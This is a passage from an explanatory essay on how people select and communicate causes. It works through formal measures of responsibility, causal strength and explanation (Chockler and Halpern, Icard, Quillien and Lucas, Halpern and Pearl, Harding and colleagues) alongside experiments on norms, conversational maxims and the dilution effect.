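Few everyday causes meet that criterion, so *robustness* is more useful. A cause is robust if the effect would still have followed had the other conditions been somewhat different. A spark on sawdust will start a fire in almost any workshop, because almost all of them contain oxygen. The spark is therefore a more robust cause than the oxygen, which leads to a fire only if there happens to be a spark.

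In *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, Quillien and Lucas (2023) suggest that people select causes that help them predict events and intervene. Robust causes do this because they carry over from one situation to the next. An owner who learns that a spark burned down her workshop can put a guard on the grinder, but she can do very little about the oxygen. On this view, people have a good reason for the selection that Mill considered capricious.

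### Putting numbers on a cause

Researchers have turned some of these criteria into formulas. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure how close an event came to being necessary for the outcome. They find the smallest number of other changes, N, that would make the outcome depend on the event, and define the event's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(N + 1). An event that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

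Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. Changing one vote would not change the winner, but if five other voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5 and that one vote would have been decisive. N is therefore 5, and each voter has responsibility 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6. If the candidate had instead won 6–5, every vote for the winner would already have been decisive, so N would be 0 and each of those voters would have responsibility 1/(0 + 1) = 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the same two figures.

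Chockler and Halpern also define *blame*, for people who don't know everything about the situation. They represent what a person knows as an *epistemic state*, the set of situations she considers possible and a probability for each. Her blame is her average responsibility across those situations, weighted by their probabilities. For example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10.

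Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado tested a modified form of the responsibility measure on teams who counted triangles in a picture and won or lost on their combined accuracy. The modified measure predicted how people shared out responsibility better than a simple counterfactual test or a measure of how far each player's count was from the correct number. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) claims only that the measure matches people's judgements "at a qualitative level".

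Responsibility doesn't measure how common a cause is, so it doesn't help choose between the spark and the oxygen as causes of the workshop fire. The fire already depends on both, so N is 0 and responsibility is 1 for each.

Icard and colleagues' measure of *causal strength* does. They suggest that people sometimes imagine the cause absent and check whether it was necessary, and sometimes imagine it present and check whether it would generally have been sufficient. Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, had already written this out as a procedure that someone could repeat many times and average. The more normal a cause is, the more often people imagine it present. For a cause C and another cause A:

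strength of C = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency

When the outcome needs both causes, C was certainly necessary, so its necessity is 1. It is sufficient only if A is there too, so its sufficiency is P(A). The formula becomes:

strength of C = P(C)P(A) − P(C) + 1

Suppose sparks land on the sawdust one day in ten and oxygen is present 99% of the time. The strength of the spark is 0.1 × 0.99 − 0.1 + 1 = 0.999. The strength of the oxygen is 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.99 + 1 = 0.109. The spark scores high because people mostly imagine it absent, and without it there is no fire. The oxygen scores low because people mostly imagine it present, and there is usually still no fire for lack of a spark.

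The strength of one cause also depends on how normal the other is. In an experiment that Icard and colleagues wanted to explain, Alex wins a game if a coin comes up heads and two dice total more than some number. He gets heads and rolls a 12. If he needed more than 2 (probability 35/36), the coin's strength as a cause is about 0.99. If he needed more than 11 (probability 1/36), it falls to 0.51. Participants also saw the coin as less of a cause when the roll was unlikely.

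The formula also yields a prediction that Icard and colleagues believed was new. If either cause would have been enough and both occurred, C was fully sufficient but not necessary, so its strength is P(C). An abnormal cause should then seem weaker. They tested this in two online experiments, with 426 and 370 participants after excluding those who misunderstood the story. In one story, Billy and Suzy enter a room and a motion detector goes off. The versions differed in whether Billy was supposed to be there and whether the detector needed one person or two. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused it to go off. The second experiment used events that were likely or unlikely instead of permitted or forbidden.

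| Average agreement that the event was the cause | Abnormal event | Normal event |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, both causes needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Rules, either cause enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Likelihood, both causes needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Likelihood, either cause enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The prediction held in both experiments. Blame does not easily explain the result, since people considered Billy less of a cause when he was behaving worse. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments tested the direction of the effect, not whether people imagine cases in the way the formula assumes.

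Quillien and Lucas replaced necessity and sufficiency with a correlation. In simple cases like the workshop, they propose, people imagine many ways the situation could have gone and judge a cause by how closely it goes together with the outcome across all of them. The cases people imagine stay close to what actually happened. The chance of imagining that X has the value x is:

s × δ(x) + (1 − s) × Pr(x)

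Here δ(x) is 1 if X really had that value and 0 if it did not, Pr(x) is the ordinary probability, and s sets how strongly people stick to the facts. The best fit in their experiments was s = 0.73. With that value, people would imagine a spark in the workshop about 76% of the time and oxygen 99.7% of the time. The correlation with the fire is then 0.99 for the spark and 0.09 for the oxygen, so the spark ranks well above the oxygen in this model too.

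### Where the criteria conflict

When Quillien and Lucas compared the two models on nine existing studies, both fitted well. Most research had used stories with two causes, but telling the models apart requires at least three. To see why, suppose that two sparks landed in the workshop at once and either would have started the fire. The table keeps the same probabilities as before. Icard and colleagues' formula covers two causes, so the calculation extends it to three by holding the other spark at its actual value when testing necessity.

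| Measure | Oxygen | Each spark |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1 | 0.5 |
| Causal strength (Icard and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Correlation (Quillien and Lucas) | 0.20 | 0.43 |

Oxygen now scores higher on two of the measures, because it is still necessary and neither spark is. Most people would presumably still blame the sparks. The case has the same structure as the beetle with two mutations, where Lipton chose the necessary cause. But he was comparing the beetle with one whose wings did not grow, and a difference in temperature can explain that contrast, whereas the burnt workshop and its neighbour both had oxygen. Necessity therefore seems to be a way of choosing among causes that already differ between fact and foil, not an alternative to contrast. In four new experiments, Quillien and Lucas found that their model fitted people's judgements better than Icard and colleagues' did.

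Other conflicts are harder to settle:

- Miller lists recency among the criteria for selection, partly because Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram had found that people undo recent events more readily than earlier ones. Yet Hilton and colleagues found little preference for the recent cause when both were of the same kind.
- Mr Jones's route stood out because it was abnormal, whereas people undid Mr Bianchi's stop at the bar even when it was normal. Control may simply outweigh abnormality, but it could also depend on the story.
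- People preferred one illness to three, but they don't always want a single cause. John Leddo and colleagues asked why Fred went to a restaurant, and participants rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" above "Fred was hungry". For actions that failed, one cause was enough.

The experiments show that each of these features can affect a judgement. They provide much less evidence about how people weigh the features against one another, because each experiment varied only one or two at a time. Participants also usually had the whole story in front of them, so they did not have to find the causes themselves.

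In *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation*, Droop, Quillien and Bramley (2025) had people both infer what caused an event and choose which cause to give. In one story, a contestant on a cookery show passes by finishing a main course or a dessert that the judge likes. The 284 participants could see which dishes the contestant had finished but had to infer which ones the judge had liked. They then chose one explanation from a list.

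The researchers' model combined inference with Quillien and Lucas's account of selection. When both dishes were finished and the contestant passed, people tended to cite the rarer of the two. Earlier research had found the opposite preference in simpler cases where either cause was enough, but the model predicted the preference for the rarer dish because each dish also needed the judge's approval. Across all the stories, people chose something they had inferred 61% of the time, more often than the model predicted. The model's predictions correlated with people's average choices at 0.74, which rose to 0.78 without the selection part. Removing the inference part made the fit worse. Droop and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for later work, that people cite what they have inferred because it saves the listener from working it out.

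## How does an explanation pass from one person to another?

A speaker is being cooperative when they mention what the listener would otherwise have to work out. Hilton argued that explanations in general follow Grice's rules of cooperative conversation. Grice observed that people in a conversation usually share some purpose, such as exchanging information, and that each expects the other to say things that serve that purpose. He called this the *cooperative principle* and sorted the maxims that follow from it into four groups.

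Suppose someone who knows nothing about rockets asks why Challenger exploded and is told, "Because it was launched in cold weather."

| Maxims | What a speaker should do | What this means for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | The cold must have contributed, and so must the unstated steps between the cold and the explosion |
| Quantity | Say as much as the listener needs, and no more | If the listener already knows about the cold, talk about the seals |
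| Relation | Be relevant | The listener must know, or learn, that rubber seals closed the boosters and that cold stiffens rubber |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | Don't say "O-rings" to someone who doesn't know that these are the seals |

The first row is mainly about the shuttle. The other three depend on the listener, so a sentence that is a good explanation for an engineer can be useless to a child.

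The maxims can conflict, as quality and quantity do in the trade-off Hilton saw in the Challenger reports between a probable answer and an informative one. Speakers also break maxims to hint at something. If a guest describes the food at a party as "certainly healthy", listeners will gather that he didn't enjoy it. Grice called such hints *implicatures*, and explanations can produce them by accident. Someone who hears that the cold destroyed Challenger may conclude that the shuttle's design was sound.

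### Telling people what they don't know

Hilton and Knott tested the idea that an explanation should add to what the listener knows. They asked people to rate explanations of why a man ate in a restaurant. "He had money in his pocket" seemed more informative and relevant to participants who already knew he was hungry.

Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues (1993), in *Attribution in conversational context*, studied people who had to produce the explanation themselves. As Miller describes it, participants read a police report about George, who faced a charge of assault after a fight at school. The report covered both George himself and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then explained the assault to another "participant", really a researcher, who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances, or about neither. People tended to give a single abnormal cause that they thought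 the listener didn't know. In the second of two experiments, speakers changed their explanation of the same event depending on what each listener knew about it.

That experiment also compared people who were high and low in *self-monitoring*, the tendency to watch how one comes across and adjust to the people around one. High self-monitors tailored their explanations no more than low self-monitors did, and if anything less. Fitting an explanation to the listener may therefore be an ordinary part of answering a question rather than a special social skill. But the researchers had told participants what the listener knew, which a speaker usually has to guess.

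### Do irrelevant details weaken an explanation?

Under the maxims of quantity, speakers should also avoid saying too much. Miller supports this with research on the *dilution effect*, in which irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 undergraduates to predict a student's grade average. Some learned only how many hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Others also learned, for example, that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and that his friends considered him honest. At least 80% of students in a pretest had rated each of these added details as useless for predicting grades.

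The students knew that the average grade was about 3.0. Predictions were on average 0.58 away from it among those who learned only Robert's study hours, and 0.32 away among those who also learned the extra details. This dilution was stronger among participants who expected to justify their predictions in an interview, with the distance falling from 0.62 to 0.11. Their notes suggest that they tried hard to use every detail. One decided that Robert's cheerfulness showed superficiality, and another that his sport showed he had plenty of energy.

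Tetlock and Boettger suggested that this response might be reasonable. People rarely mention irrelevant things in conversation, so participants could have assumed that the experimenter included the details for a reason. Miller reports that in a later study, Tetlock and other colleagues told some participants that the information was randomly selected from the person's history, and the dilution effect disappeared. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, also found no dilution when they gave people reason to doubt that the usual rules of conversation applied.

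In *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* (2007), Kemmelmeier reanalysed Igou and Bless's data and found little support for their conclusion. He also pointed out that dilution occurs in accounting audits, where the auditor can't assume that the client is trying to be helpful. Igou defended the conversational account in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007) and argued that Kemmelmeier's motivational explanation had limitations.

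In *The dilution effect*, Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017) had witnesses supply the information, so that it would not seem to come from the experimenter. Participants read about a death in Paris and rated, in effect from 0 to 100, how likely it was that the defendant had assaulted the victim. When a reliable witness described the defendant's threats against the victim, the average rating rose from 59 to 66. Another group also heard an unreliable witness say that the defendant took long strides and wore bright colours, and their average rating went from 63 to 61. Madsen and colleagues concluded that dilution does not have a conversational basis. However, participants may still have wondered why a short summary of a murder case mentioned the defendant's clothes.

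A second study found dilution when the unreliable witness supplied the irrelevant details but not when the reliable one did. The comparison is hard to interpret because the study swapped both witnesses' roles. When the reliable witness supplied the irrelevant details, the threats came from the unreliable one and lowered the ratings, so there was no persuasive evidence to dilute.

The participants in all these experiments were making predictions or judging guilt, so the results may not apply to explanations. If they do, Miller's advice to leave out irrelevant causes is sound on either account of dilution. The conversational account also suggests that a system that has to show a long list of causes could reduce dilution by warning users that nobody has selected the causes for relevance.

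Leaving out relevant causes also has drawbacks. Miller describes a study in which Todd Kulesza and colleagues varied how correct a song recommender's explanations were and how many of the underlying causes they covered. People understood the system best when the explanations were both correct and complete, although these took more effort to use. They liked correct but incomplete explanations least, and asked for more clarification when given them.

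### Ruling out what the listener thought possible

Halpern and Pearl gave a precise definition of what counts as news to a listener. In the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, they define an explanation relative to the explainee's epistemic state, the set of situations she considers possible. A fact explains an event for her if it meets four conditions:

- **EX1.** The event happens in every situation she considers possible, so she isn't in doubt about whether it happened.
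- **EX2.** In each of those situations where the fact is true, it is a sufficient cause of the event.
- **EX3.** The fact contains nothing superfluous, so no part of it would meet EX2 alone.
- **EX4.** She considers it possible that the fact is true and possible that it is false.

The owner of the burnt workshop knows that the air contained oxygen and that either a spark or a wiring fault would have started a fire. On any given day, she would have put the chance of a spark at 10% and the chance of a wiring fault at 1%, and treated the two as independent. Since there was a fire, she can rule out that neither occurred, which leaves a spark alone, a wiring fault alone, or both. Somebody then tells her that a spark landed on the sawdust.

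| Spark | Wiring fault | Probability given the fire | Probability after she hears about the spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 91% | 99% |
| no | yes | 8% | 0 |
| yes | yes | 1% | 1% |

The statement rules out the second situation. It meets EX4 because the owner had considered both possibilities, and EX2 because the spark is a cause of the fire in both remaining situations. Oxygen fails EX4 because she already knew about it. So for this listener, the definition of an explanation gives a reason to prefer the spark to the oxygen, which the definition of an actual cause did not.

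Miller describes the explanation as removing situations until the cause can be uniquely identified. Halpern and Pearl's conditions are weaker, because the owner still can't rule out a wiring fault in addition to the spark. If both occurred, Halpern's 2015 definition would count the spark as only part of a cause, which creates a technical difficulty. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) sets out his revised definition of explanation, which deals with this by requiring only that some part of the explanation belong to a cause.

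Different listeners need different explanations because they know different things. Halpern and Pearl borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer needs to hear about his job, while someone who already knows about his job needs to hear that asbestos causes cancer, which is part of the causal model. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) notes that the same framework can represent a listener who is unsure of the model, by adding an exogenous variable whose value determines which model is correct.

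Many everyday explanations don't quite meet the definition. For example, a friend might explain Victoria's tan by saying that she has been to the Canary Islands. The explanation fails EX2 if the listener thinks it may have been cloudy there and that Victoria may have used a tanning salon. If the listener is 90% sure that it was sunny, given the tan and the trip, Halpern and Pearl call the trip a *partial explanation* with a goodness of 0.9.

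They also consider a listener who allows a remote chance that some gas other than oxygen fed a fire. The presence of oxygen is now new information to her, and it is a very good partial explanation, but it has little *explanatory power*. Gärdenfors measures explanatory power as the probability of the event given the fact in question, based on what was known before the event was observed. With the workshop's figures, the chance of a fire was 10.9% before anyone knew what had happened. Learning that there was oxygen would barely change that figure, whereas learning about the spark would raise it to 100%.

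The definition does not ensure that the explainer has correct beliefs about the listener. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (2020) points out that Halpern and Pearl do not discuss how the explainer's beliefs may differ from the listener's, or whether the explainer's beliefs are adequate. A fire investigator who wrongly assumes that the owner has heard about the spark will leave it out. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* adds a speaker to the definition, using the rational speech act model of how people choose and interpret words.

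### Defending a claim and checking that it was understood

A listener might doubt the claim that a speaker is explaining. Antaki and Leudar (1992), in *Explaining in conversation*, argued that people often use the form of an explanation to defend what they have said. "The water is hot because the central heating is on" explains the hot water to someone who has just felt it, but is an argument that the water is hot to someone who doubts it. They analysed one conversation and found that most of the apparent causal attributions in it were backing for a claim. One conversation can't show how common this is, but it does show that wording alone doesn't reveal whether a speaker is explaining a fact or arguing for it.

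An explainer therefore has to be ready to support the causes they cite. In Miller's arthropod example, when the person asks how the agent knows that spiders have eight legs, they are challenging a claim the agent relied on, not asking about the particular animal.

The philosopher Douglas Walton included such challenges in a formal model of explanatory dialogue, which has opening, exploration and closing stages. The model has rules for how the dialogue begins, what each person may say and in what order, and when it ends. The owner would open the dialogue by asking why her workshop burned down. The two would then explore the investigator's answer, and the owner would question whatever she found unclear or doubtful.

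Walton paid particular attention to the closing stage, because the explainer needs to check that the explanation has worked. The owner may say she understands when she doesn't. She may also repeat the explanation without understanding it, which is why the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that a real test has to use new questions. Walton therefore has the explainer examine the explainee. The investigator might ask whether it would be safe to use a welding torch where the grinder had been. If the owner says yes because the grinder has gone, she has remembered the explanation but not understood it.

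If she fails the test, the investigator explains again and asks another question. This could go on indefinitely, so Walton allows the dialogue to end for practical reasons. Arioua and Croitoru later extended his model with a record of what each person has claimed and understood, which prevents circular arguments. They also added rules for pausing the explanation to argue about a claim and then returning to it. Miller considers Walton's model idealised and unable to cover every exchange, but still a useful step towards a dialogue system. Teachers test people's understanding in this way, but most explainers probably accept a nod as sufficient evidence of it.

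### How does the explainee judge an explanation?

Someone can understand an explanation and still reject it. The philosopher Paul Thagard proposed seven principles for how explanations relate to what a person already believes. He held that people are more likely to accept an explanation that coheres with their other beliefs. Other things being equal, they should also prefer explanations that cite fewer causes (simplicity) and that account for more events (generality).

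Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall tested the last two claims with the story of the tired and nauseous patient. Pregnancy and the combination of three separate causes both explain all her symptoms, so comparing them tests simplicity. Pregnancy and a stomach virus are each a single cause, but the virus explains only the nausea, so comparing pregnancy with the virus tests generality. Participants rated pregnancy as both more probable and a better explanation than the alternatives.

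In Lombrozo's follow-up, people leaned towards a single disease even when they knew how common each disease was (its *base rate*). A doctor who has to convince a patient that she has two illnesses should therefore tell her how often they occur together, because the separate rates are less likely to persuade her.

People also judge an explanation by what they can do with it. John McClure found that they relied less on how probable an explanation was than on whether it was useful and relevant. Nadya Vasilyeva and colleagues gave participants different tasks involving organisms, such as sorting them into groups or working out what their traits were for. Participants rated an explanation more highly when it was the kind their task required.

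A belief can also gain or lose value through explanation. Jesse Preston and Nicholas Epley gave people a psychological finding that was new to them. Some listed observations that it could explain, and others listed observations that could explain it. Both groups then thought the finding was more likely to be true than a control group did, but the first group valued it more and the second valued it less.

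### When explainer and explainee want different things

A person's goal can change which true explanation they want. In *Goal-based Explanation Evaluation* (Leake, 1991), a company goes bankrupt because of bad management and high local taxes, either of which would have been enough. A local politician who wants to prevent more bankruptcies can do something about taxes but not about managers. For a shareholder in a company in a low-tax state, bad management is the more useful explanation. An explainer who knows what each person wants the explanation for can give both a satisfactory answer.

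The difficulty is greater when the explainer has a goal that the explainee doesn't share. Leake gives an example from the film *Breaking Away*. A used-car salesman is giving a buyer a test drive when the car stalls and won't restart. He knows the car is in bad condition, but says he must have filled it with expensive petrol by mistake, and that this car hates expensive petrol. The explanation shifts the blame from the car to him and makes the car sound cheap to run.

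The salesman breaks Grice's maxims of quality, but the buyer can't tell. His explanation could meet all four of Halpern and Pearl's conditions, because those conditions concern only what the listener considers possible. Halpern and Pearl point out that it would be easy to add a condition requiring the explanation to be true. That would improve the definition but wouldn't help the buyer. Walton's examination wouldn't expose the salesman either. He could ask her what would happen if she filled the tank with expensive petrol, and she could give the "right" answer and still know nothing about the state of the car.

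Explainers can also influence people without saying anything false. Malle and colleagues studied how small changes in wording do this. If someone asks why a woman went back into her house, "The key is in the house" and "She thinks the key is in the house" give the same reason, but the second suggests that the speaker may disagree with her.

Listeners make some allowance for the explainer's interests. David Dodd and Jeffrey Bradshaw gave people an account of a road accident that came either from a neutral bystander or from one of the drivers. Participants trusted the bystander more. When the bystander's account included a false assumption, they later remembered it as fact, even if they had seen what really happened. This did not happen when the account came from the driver. Miller expects users to be similarly wary of AI systems, and warns that people who doubt a system's decisions may think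 its explanations are biased too.

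## Can choosing causes be separated from communicating them?

Miller treats determining an event's causes, selecting some of them, and communicating them to someone as separate steps. On his definitions, someone investigating the workshop fire finds its causes, selects the spark, and only then talks to the owner. Experiments on norms raise doubts about whether people find causes before selecting among them. Other researchers doubt that the selection is finished before the conversation starts, or that the investigator makes it alone.

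### Do norms help to decide what caused what?

The story about the receptionist who runs out of pens comes from a 2008 experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser. In their version, both assistants and professors usually take pens, even though the rules forbid professors from taking them. One morning a professor and an assistant each took pens, and the problem depended equally on both. Yet the 18 undergraduates in the study tended to agree that the professor caused it and to disagree that the assistant did.

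The participants' answers about the assistant are the problem for Miller. If people first listed the causes and then chose the best one to mention, they should have agreed that the assistant caused the problem too, even if they preferred to mention the professor. *Causal selection and egalitarianism* (Bebb and Beebee, 2024) cites 15 later studies that confirm the result and calls it one of the most robust findings in experimental philosophy.

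The students may have been using the word "caused" to blame the professor. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) tested this with stories in which something breaks a norm but nobody is to blame. The study had 3,422 participants, 327 of whom were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy.

In one story, a hospital patient can receive a drug only if both the pharmacist and the attending doctor sign for it. The pharmacist signs after checking the stock. The doctor signs although hospital policy forbids the drug for this condition, and the patient recovers with no ill effects. In the other story, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch the battery, but one day both do. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that one of the two candidates caused the outcome.

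| Story | Candidate that broke a norm | Candidate that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Pens (Knobe and Fraser) | Professor: 5.2 | Assistant: 2.8 |
| Drug | Doctor: 3.9 | Pharmacist: 2.5 |
| Machine | Red wire: 4.9 | Black wire: 2.7 |

The gap remained in the cases of the recovery, for which nobody deserves blame, and the wire, which nobody can seriously blame. The philosophers showed it too, which makes it less likely that participants had simply confused causing something with being at fault for it.

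Hitchcock and Knobe attribute the gap to how readily people imagine a more normal event in place of an abnormal one. People picture the professor leaving the pens alone, see that the receptionist would then have had one, and call him the cause. They seldom picture the assistant going without a pen, so they don't notice that the receptionist would have had one then too. The habit is useful because it points to the best thing to change. Making the professor obey the rules solves the problem without inconveniencing the assistant, who did nothing wrong.

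The same reasoning applies to rules that have no moral weight. In a story from an earlier study by Knobe, oiling a factory's machines is Lauren's job, not Jane's. Lauren forgets, and a machine breaks down. Jane could have kept it running by oiling it, but she might then have neglected her own work, and nobody would have known whose job the oiling was. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants gave an average of 3.34 to the claim that Lauren caused the breakdown and 0.37 to the claim that Jane did.

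If Hitchcock and Knobe are right, the ordinary idea of a cause is already selective, and people don't start from a neutral list. But they keep a neutral layer called *causal structure*, which consists of the facts about which events depended on which. The professor and the assistant have the same status in this structure. So Hitchcock and Knobe still distinguish what people work out without norms from what they select with them. They disagree with Miller only about whether the neutral part should be called "causes".

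### Did participants answer a different question?

Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann defend a neutral idea of cause. In *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions* (2015), they point out that "Did the professor cause the problem?" can be about mechanism (did his action help empty the desk?) or accountability (should he answer for it?). Participants who took the question to be about accountability would name the rule-breaker even if they thought both people had contributed equally.

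If so, the effect of norms should vanish when the experiment draws attention to the mechanism. Samland and Waldmann therefore had participants learn the causal facts from a series of separate trials rather than a story. Norms then made no difference to their causal judgements.

Samland and Waldmann's *How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences* (2016) compares three theories of why norms affect causal judgments. The first is that people want to blame the rule-breaker, so they exaggerate how much he contributed. The second, which is close to Hitchcock and Knobe's, is that people represent the causes correctly, but norms affect which alternatives they imagine when selecting a cause. The third, Samland and Waldmann's own, is that people are judging accountability. The theories make different predictions when the rule-breaker has an excuse. If a professor breaks a rule he has never heard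 of, his action is as abnormal as if he had known the rule, but he is less accountable. The results of their five experiments favoured the accountability theory.

This is good evidence that accountability explains part of the effect in stories about people. It doesn't explain the red wire case, because a wire can't be accountable for anything. Bebb and Beebee describe a possible answer from the philosopher David Rose, who found that people's causal judgements about non-living things were related to how strongly they held beliefs such as "the Earth is alive". He suggests that people treat objects as if they were agents, but that seems a strong assumption to make about a wire. Accountability also fits badly with the motion-detector experiments by Icard and colleagues, where participants considered a rule-breaker *less* of a cause if either person could have set off the detector alone.

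The learning experiment is less damaging to Hitchcock and Knobe than it first appears. They claim that norms affect which event people call the cause on a single occasion. A series of trials teaches people causal structure, meaning what generally depends on what, and Hitchcock and Knobe never claimed that norms affect that.

Bebb and Beebee doubt that experiments of this kind can settle the matter. A participant who gives the assistant a low rating may think she didn't cause the problem. Or he may think she did, but that saying so would be misleading, because anyone who asks about a problem at work probably wants to know who should have acted differently. The rating would be the same in both cases. Even if psychologists identified the mechanism behind the ratings, people could still disagree about whether it was applying the idea of a cause correctly or distorting it.

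The defence based on how people read the question is consistent with Miller's claim that people determine causes before they select any. But it also implies that participants chose an answer by working out what the questioner wanted to know. That is part of communicating, so selection would no longer belong, as it does in Miller's account, to a cognitive process that comes before the social one.

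Neither side can keep selection entirely out of determining causes, because anyone who builds a causal model has to choose what goes into it. In an example that Bebb and Beebee discuss, Jack promises to water his neighbour's plant but forgets, and the plant dies. It would have survived if Jack had watered it, but also if the Queen had. A completely neutral list of causes would therefore have to include the Queen's failure to water it. Anyone who models the plant's death leaves her out because nobody expected her to come.

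Choosing which values a variable can take raises a similar problem. Suppose an assassin gives someone 25 milligrams of a poison that kills at 20. If the model compares that dose with no poison, the assassin's choice of dose caused the death. If it compares 25 milligrams only with 20 and 30, the choice did not cause the death, since the victim would have died anyway. A court would use the first comparison, and an assassin concerned about wasting expensive poison might use the second.

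### Selection as a choice of what to say

In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Jacqueline Harding, Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard try to derive how people select causes from how they communicate. They assume that "because" statements report causes and that speakers try to be useful, and they ask how much of people's preference for some causes over others follows from these assumptions. They use the rational speech act model, a mathematical version of Grice's idea that listeners interpret a remark by asking why a cooperative speaker would make it.

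Their first example is a variant of the holiday tan that Halpern and Pearl discussed. Alice comes back from a work trip with a tan, and Bob asks her why. He knows that she would be tanned if she had been in Rome and it was sunny there, or if she had been to a tanning salon. With A for Rome, B for sun in Rome, C for the salon and E for the tan:

E = 1 if (A = 1 and B = 1) or C = 1

Harding and colleagues do not specify the probabilities. Suppose that before Bob saw Alice, he put the chance that she had been in Rome at 50%, the chance of sun there at 75% and the chance that she had used a salon at 20%, and treated the three as independent. Her tan rules out three of the eight combinations. The other five had a total probability of 0.5, so Bob doubles the probability of each to get its probability given the tan. For example, Rome with sun and no salon had a probability of 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8 =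 0.3, which becomes 0.6.

| In Rome | Sunny in Rome | Used a salon | Given the tan | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| yes | yes | no | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| yes | yes | yes | 15% | 20% | 0 |

The last two columns give Bob's beliefs after Alice replies, "Because I was in Rome." They differ in how much he infers from her answer.

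A *literal listener* only takes in what the statement means. For a situation w and a message m, his new belief is:

P₀(w | m) ∝ Prior(w) × T(m, w)

T(m, w) is 1 if the message is true in that situation and 0 if it is false, and ∝ means that Bob rescales the results to add up to 100%. His prior is what he believed after seeing the tan. Alice's message is true only where Rome was an actual cause of her tan. If she was in Rome but the sky was cloudy, the trip contributed nothing to the tan, so Bob can rule out that situation along with those in which she never went. Two situations remain, at 60% and 15%, which he rescales to 80% and 20%.

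Bob has now learned that it was sunny, although Alice didn't mention the weather. Her use of "because" let him rule out the cloudy situation. If she had only said that she had been in Rome, without offering it as the reason, he would have been about 94% sure that it was sunny.

The *speaker* predicts how such a listener will react and chooses her words accordingly. Harding and colleagues give the listener a decision to make, in which each action a has a reward R(a, w) that depends on the situation. He tends to choose the action with the highest expected reward:

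π₀(a | m) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of a after hearing m)

Here π₀(a | m) is the probability that he chooses a, and β measures how reliably he picks the best action. The usefulness of a message is the reward that he will then get in the situation that really holds:

U(m, w) = sum over all actions of π₀(a | m) × R(a, w)

The speaker prefers useful messages that take little effort to produce and understand:

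P_S(m | w) ∝ exp(β_S × [U(m, w) − Cost(m)])

Suppose Bob thinks tanning salons are dangerous and is wondering whether to warn Alice. A warning is worth 3 to him if she has been to one and −1 if she hasn't, because he would be embarrassed. Keeping quiet is worth 0. For simplicity, assume that Alice can cite either Rome or the salon without penalty, and that she and Bob always choose the best option, as Harding and colleagues mostly do.

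If Alice cites Rome, Bob, as a literal listener, puts the chance that she went to the salon at 20%. Warning her then has an expected value of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so he keeps quiet. If she cites the salon, he warns her. When Alice has only been to Rome, citing Rome is better for Bob because it spares him the embarrassment of a needless warning. When the Roman sun and the salon would each have tanned her, both are actual causes, but citing the salon is better because it leads to a warning that he values at 3. Alice then selects one of two causes solely because of Bob's decision. If he had been packing for Rome and wondering about sun cream, she would have had a reason to mention the trip.

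Finally, a *pragmatic listener* works backwards from the speaker's choice:

P_L(w | m) ∝ Prior(w) × P_S(m | w)

Bob reasons that if Alice had also used a salon, she would have told him. Since she cited Rome, he concludes that she didn't use one, and his confidence in this rises from 80% to 100%. Harding and colleagues count an explanation as good if it leaves the listener better off than no explanation would. Without an explanation, Bob would have put the chance of the salon at 40% and given a needless warning, which has a utility of −1. After hearing about Rome, he keeps quiet, which has a utility of 0, so the explanation has a goodness of 0 − (−1) = 1.

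Speakers often don't know what the listener will do with the answer, so Harding and colleagues imagine the listener playing a *manipulation game*. He picks one variable to change, and his average score is the probability that the change would alter the outcome, across the circumstances that might arise. If the burnt workshop had a 10% chance of a spark and a 99% chance of oxygen, changing whether there is a spark scores 0.99, because it matters whenever there is oxygen. Changing whether there is oxygen scores only 0.1, because it matters only when there is a spark. A speaker who wants to help should therefore cite the spark. If either of two causes would be enough on its own, changing one matters only when the other is absent, so the more common cause scores higher.

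This reproduces the pattern that Icard and colleagues found, without a separate rule favouring abnormal causes. It also predicts that listeners who know which cause is unusual can infer from an explanation whether the outcome needed both causes. Harding and colleagues cite experiments by Lara Kirfel and others in which people did so.

The pen case is harder to explain with the model, because the model's probabilities describe how often things happen, and professors in Knobe and Fraser's story regularly take pens. Frequency alone gives the speaker no reason to name the professor. She would also need to care about which change is *right*, as well as which would work, and the manipulation game doesn't reward that.

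### Which of Halpern and Pearl's conditions does the model drop?

Harding and colleagues keep only one of Halpern and Pearl's four conditions on an explanation, EX1, which says that the listener already knows the event happened. They reject the other three as requirements because a speaker who aims to be useful will meet them only when they help.

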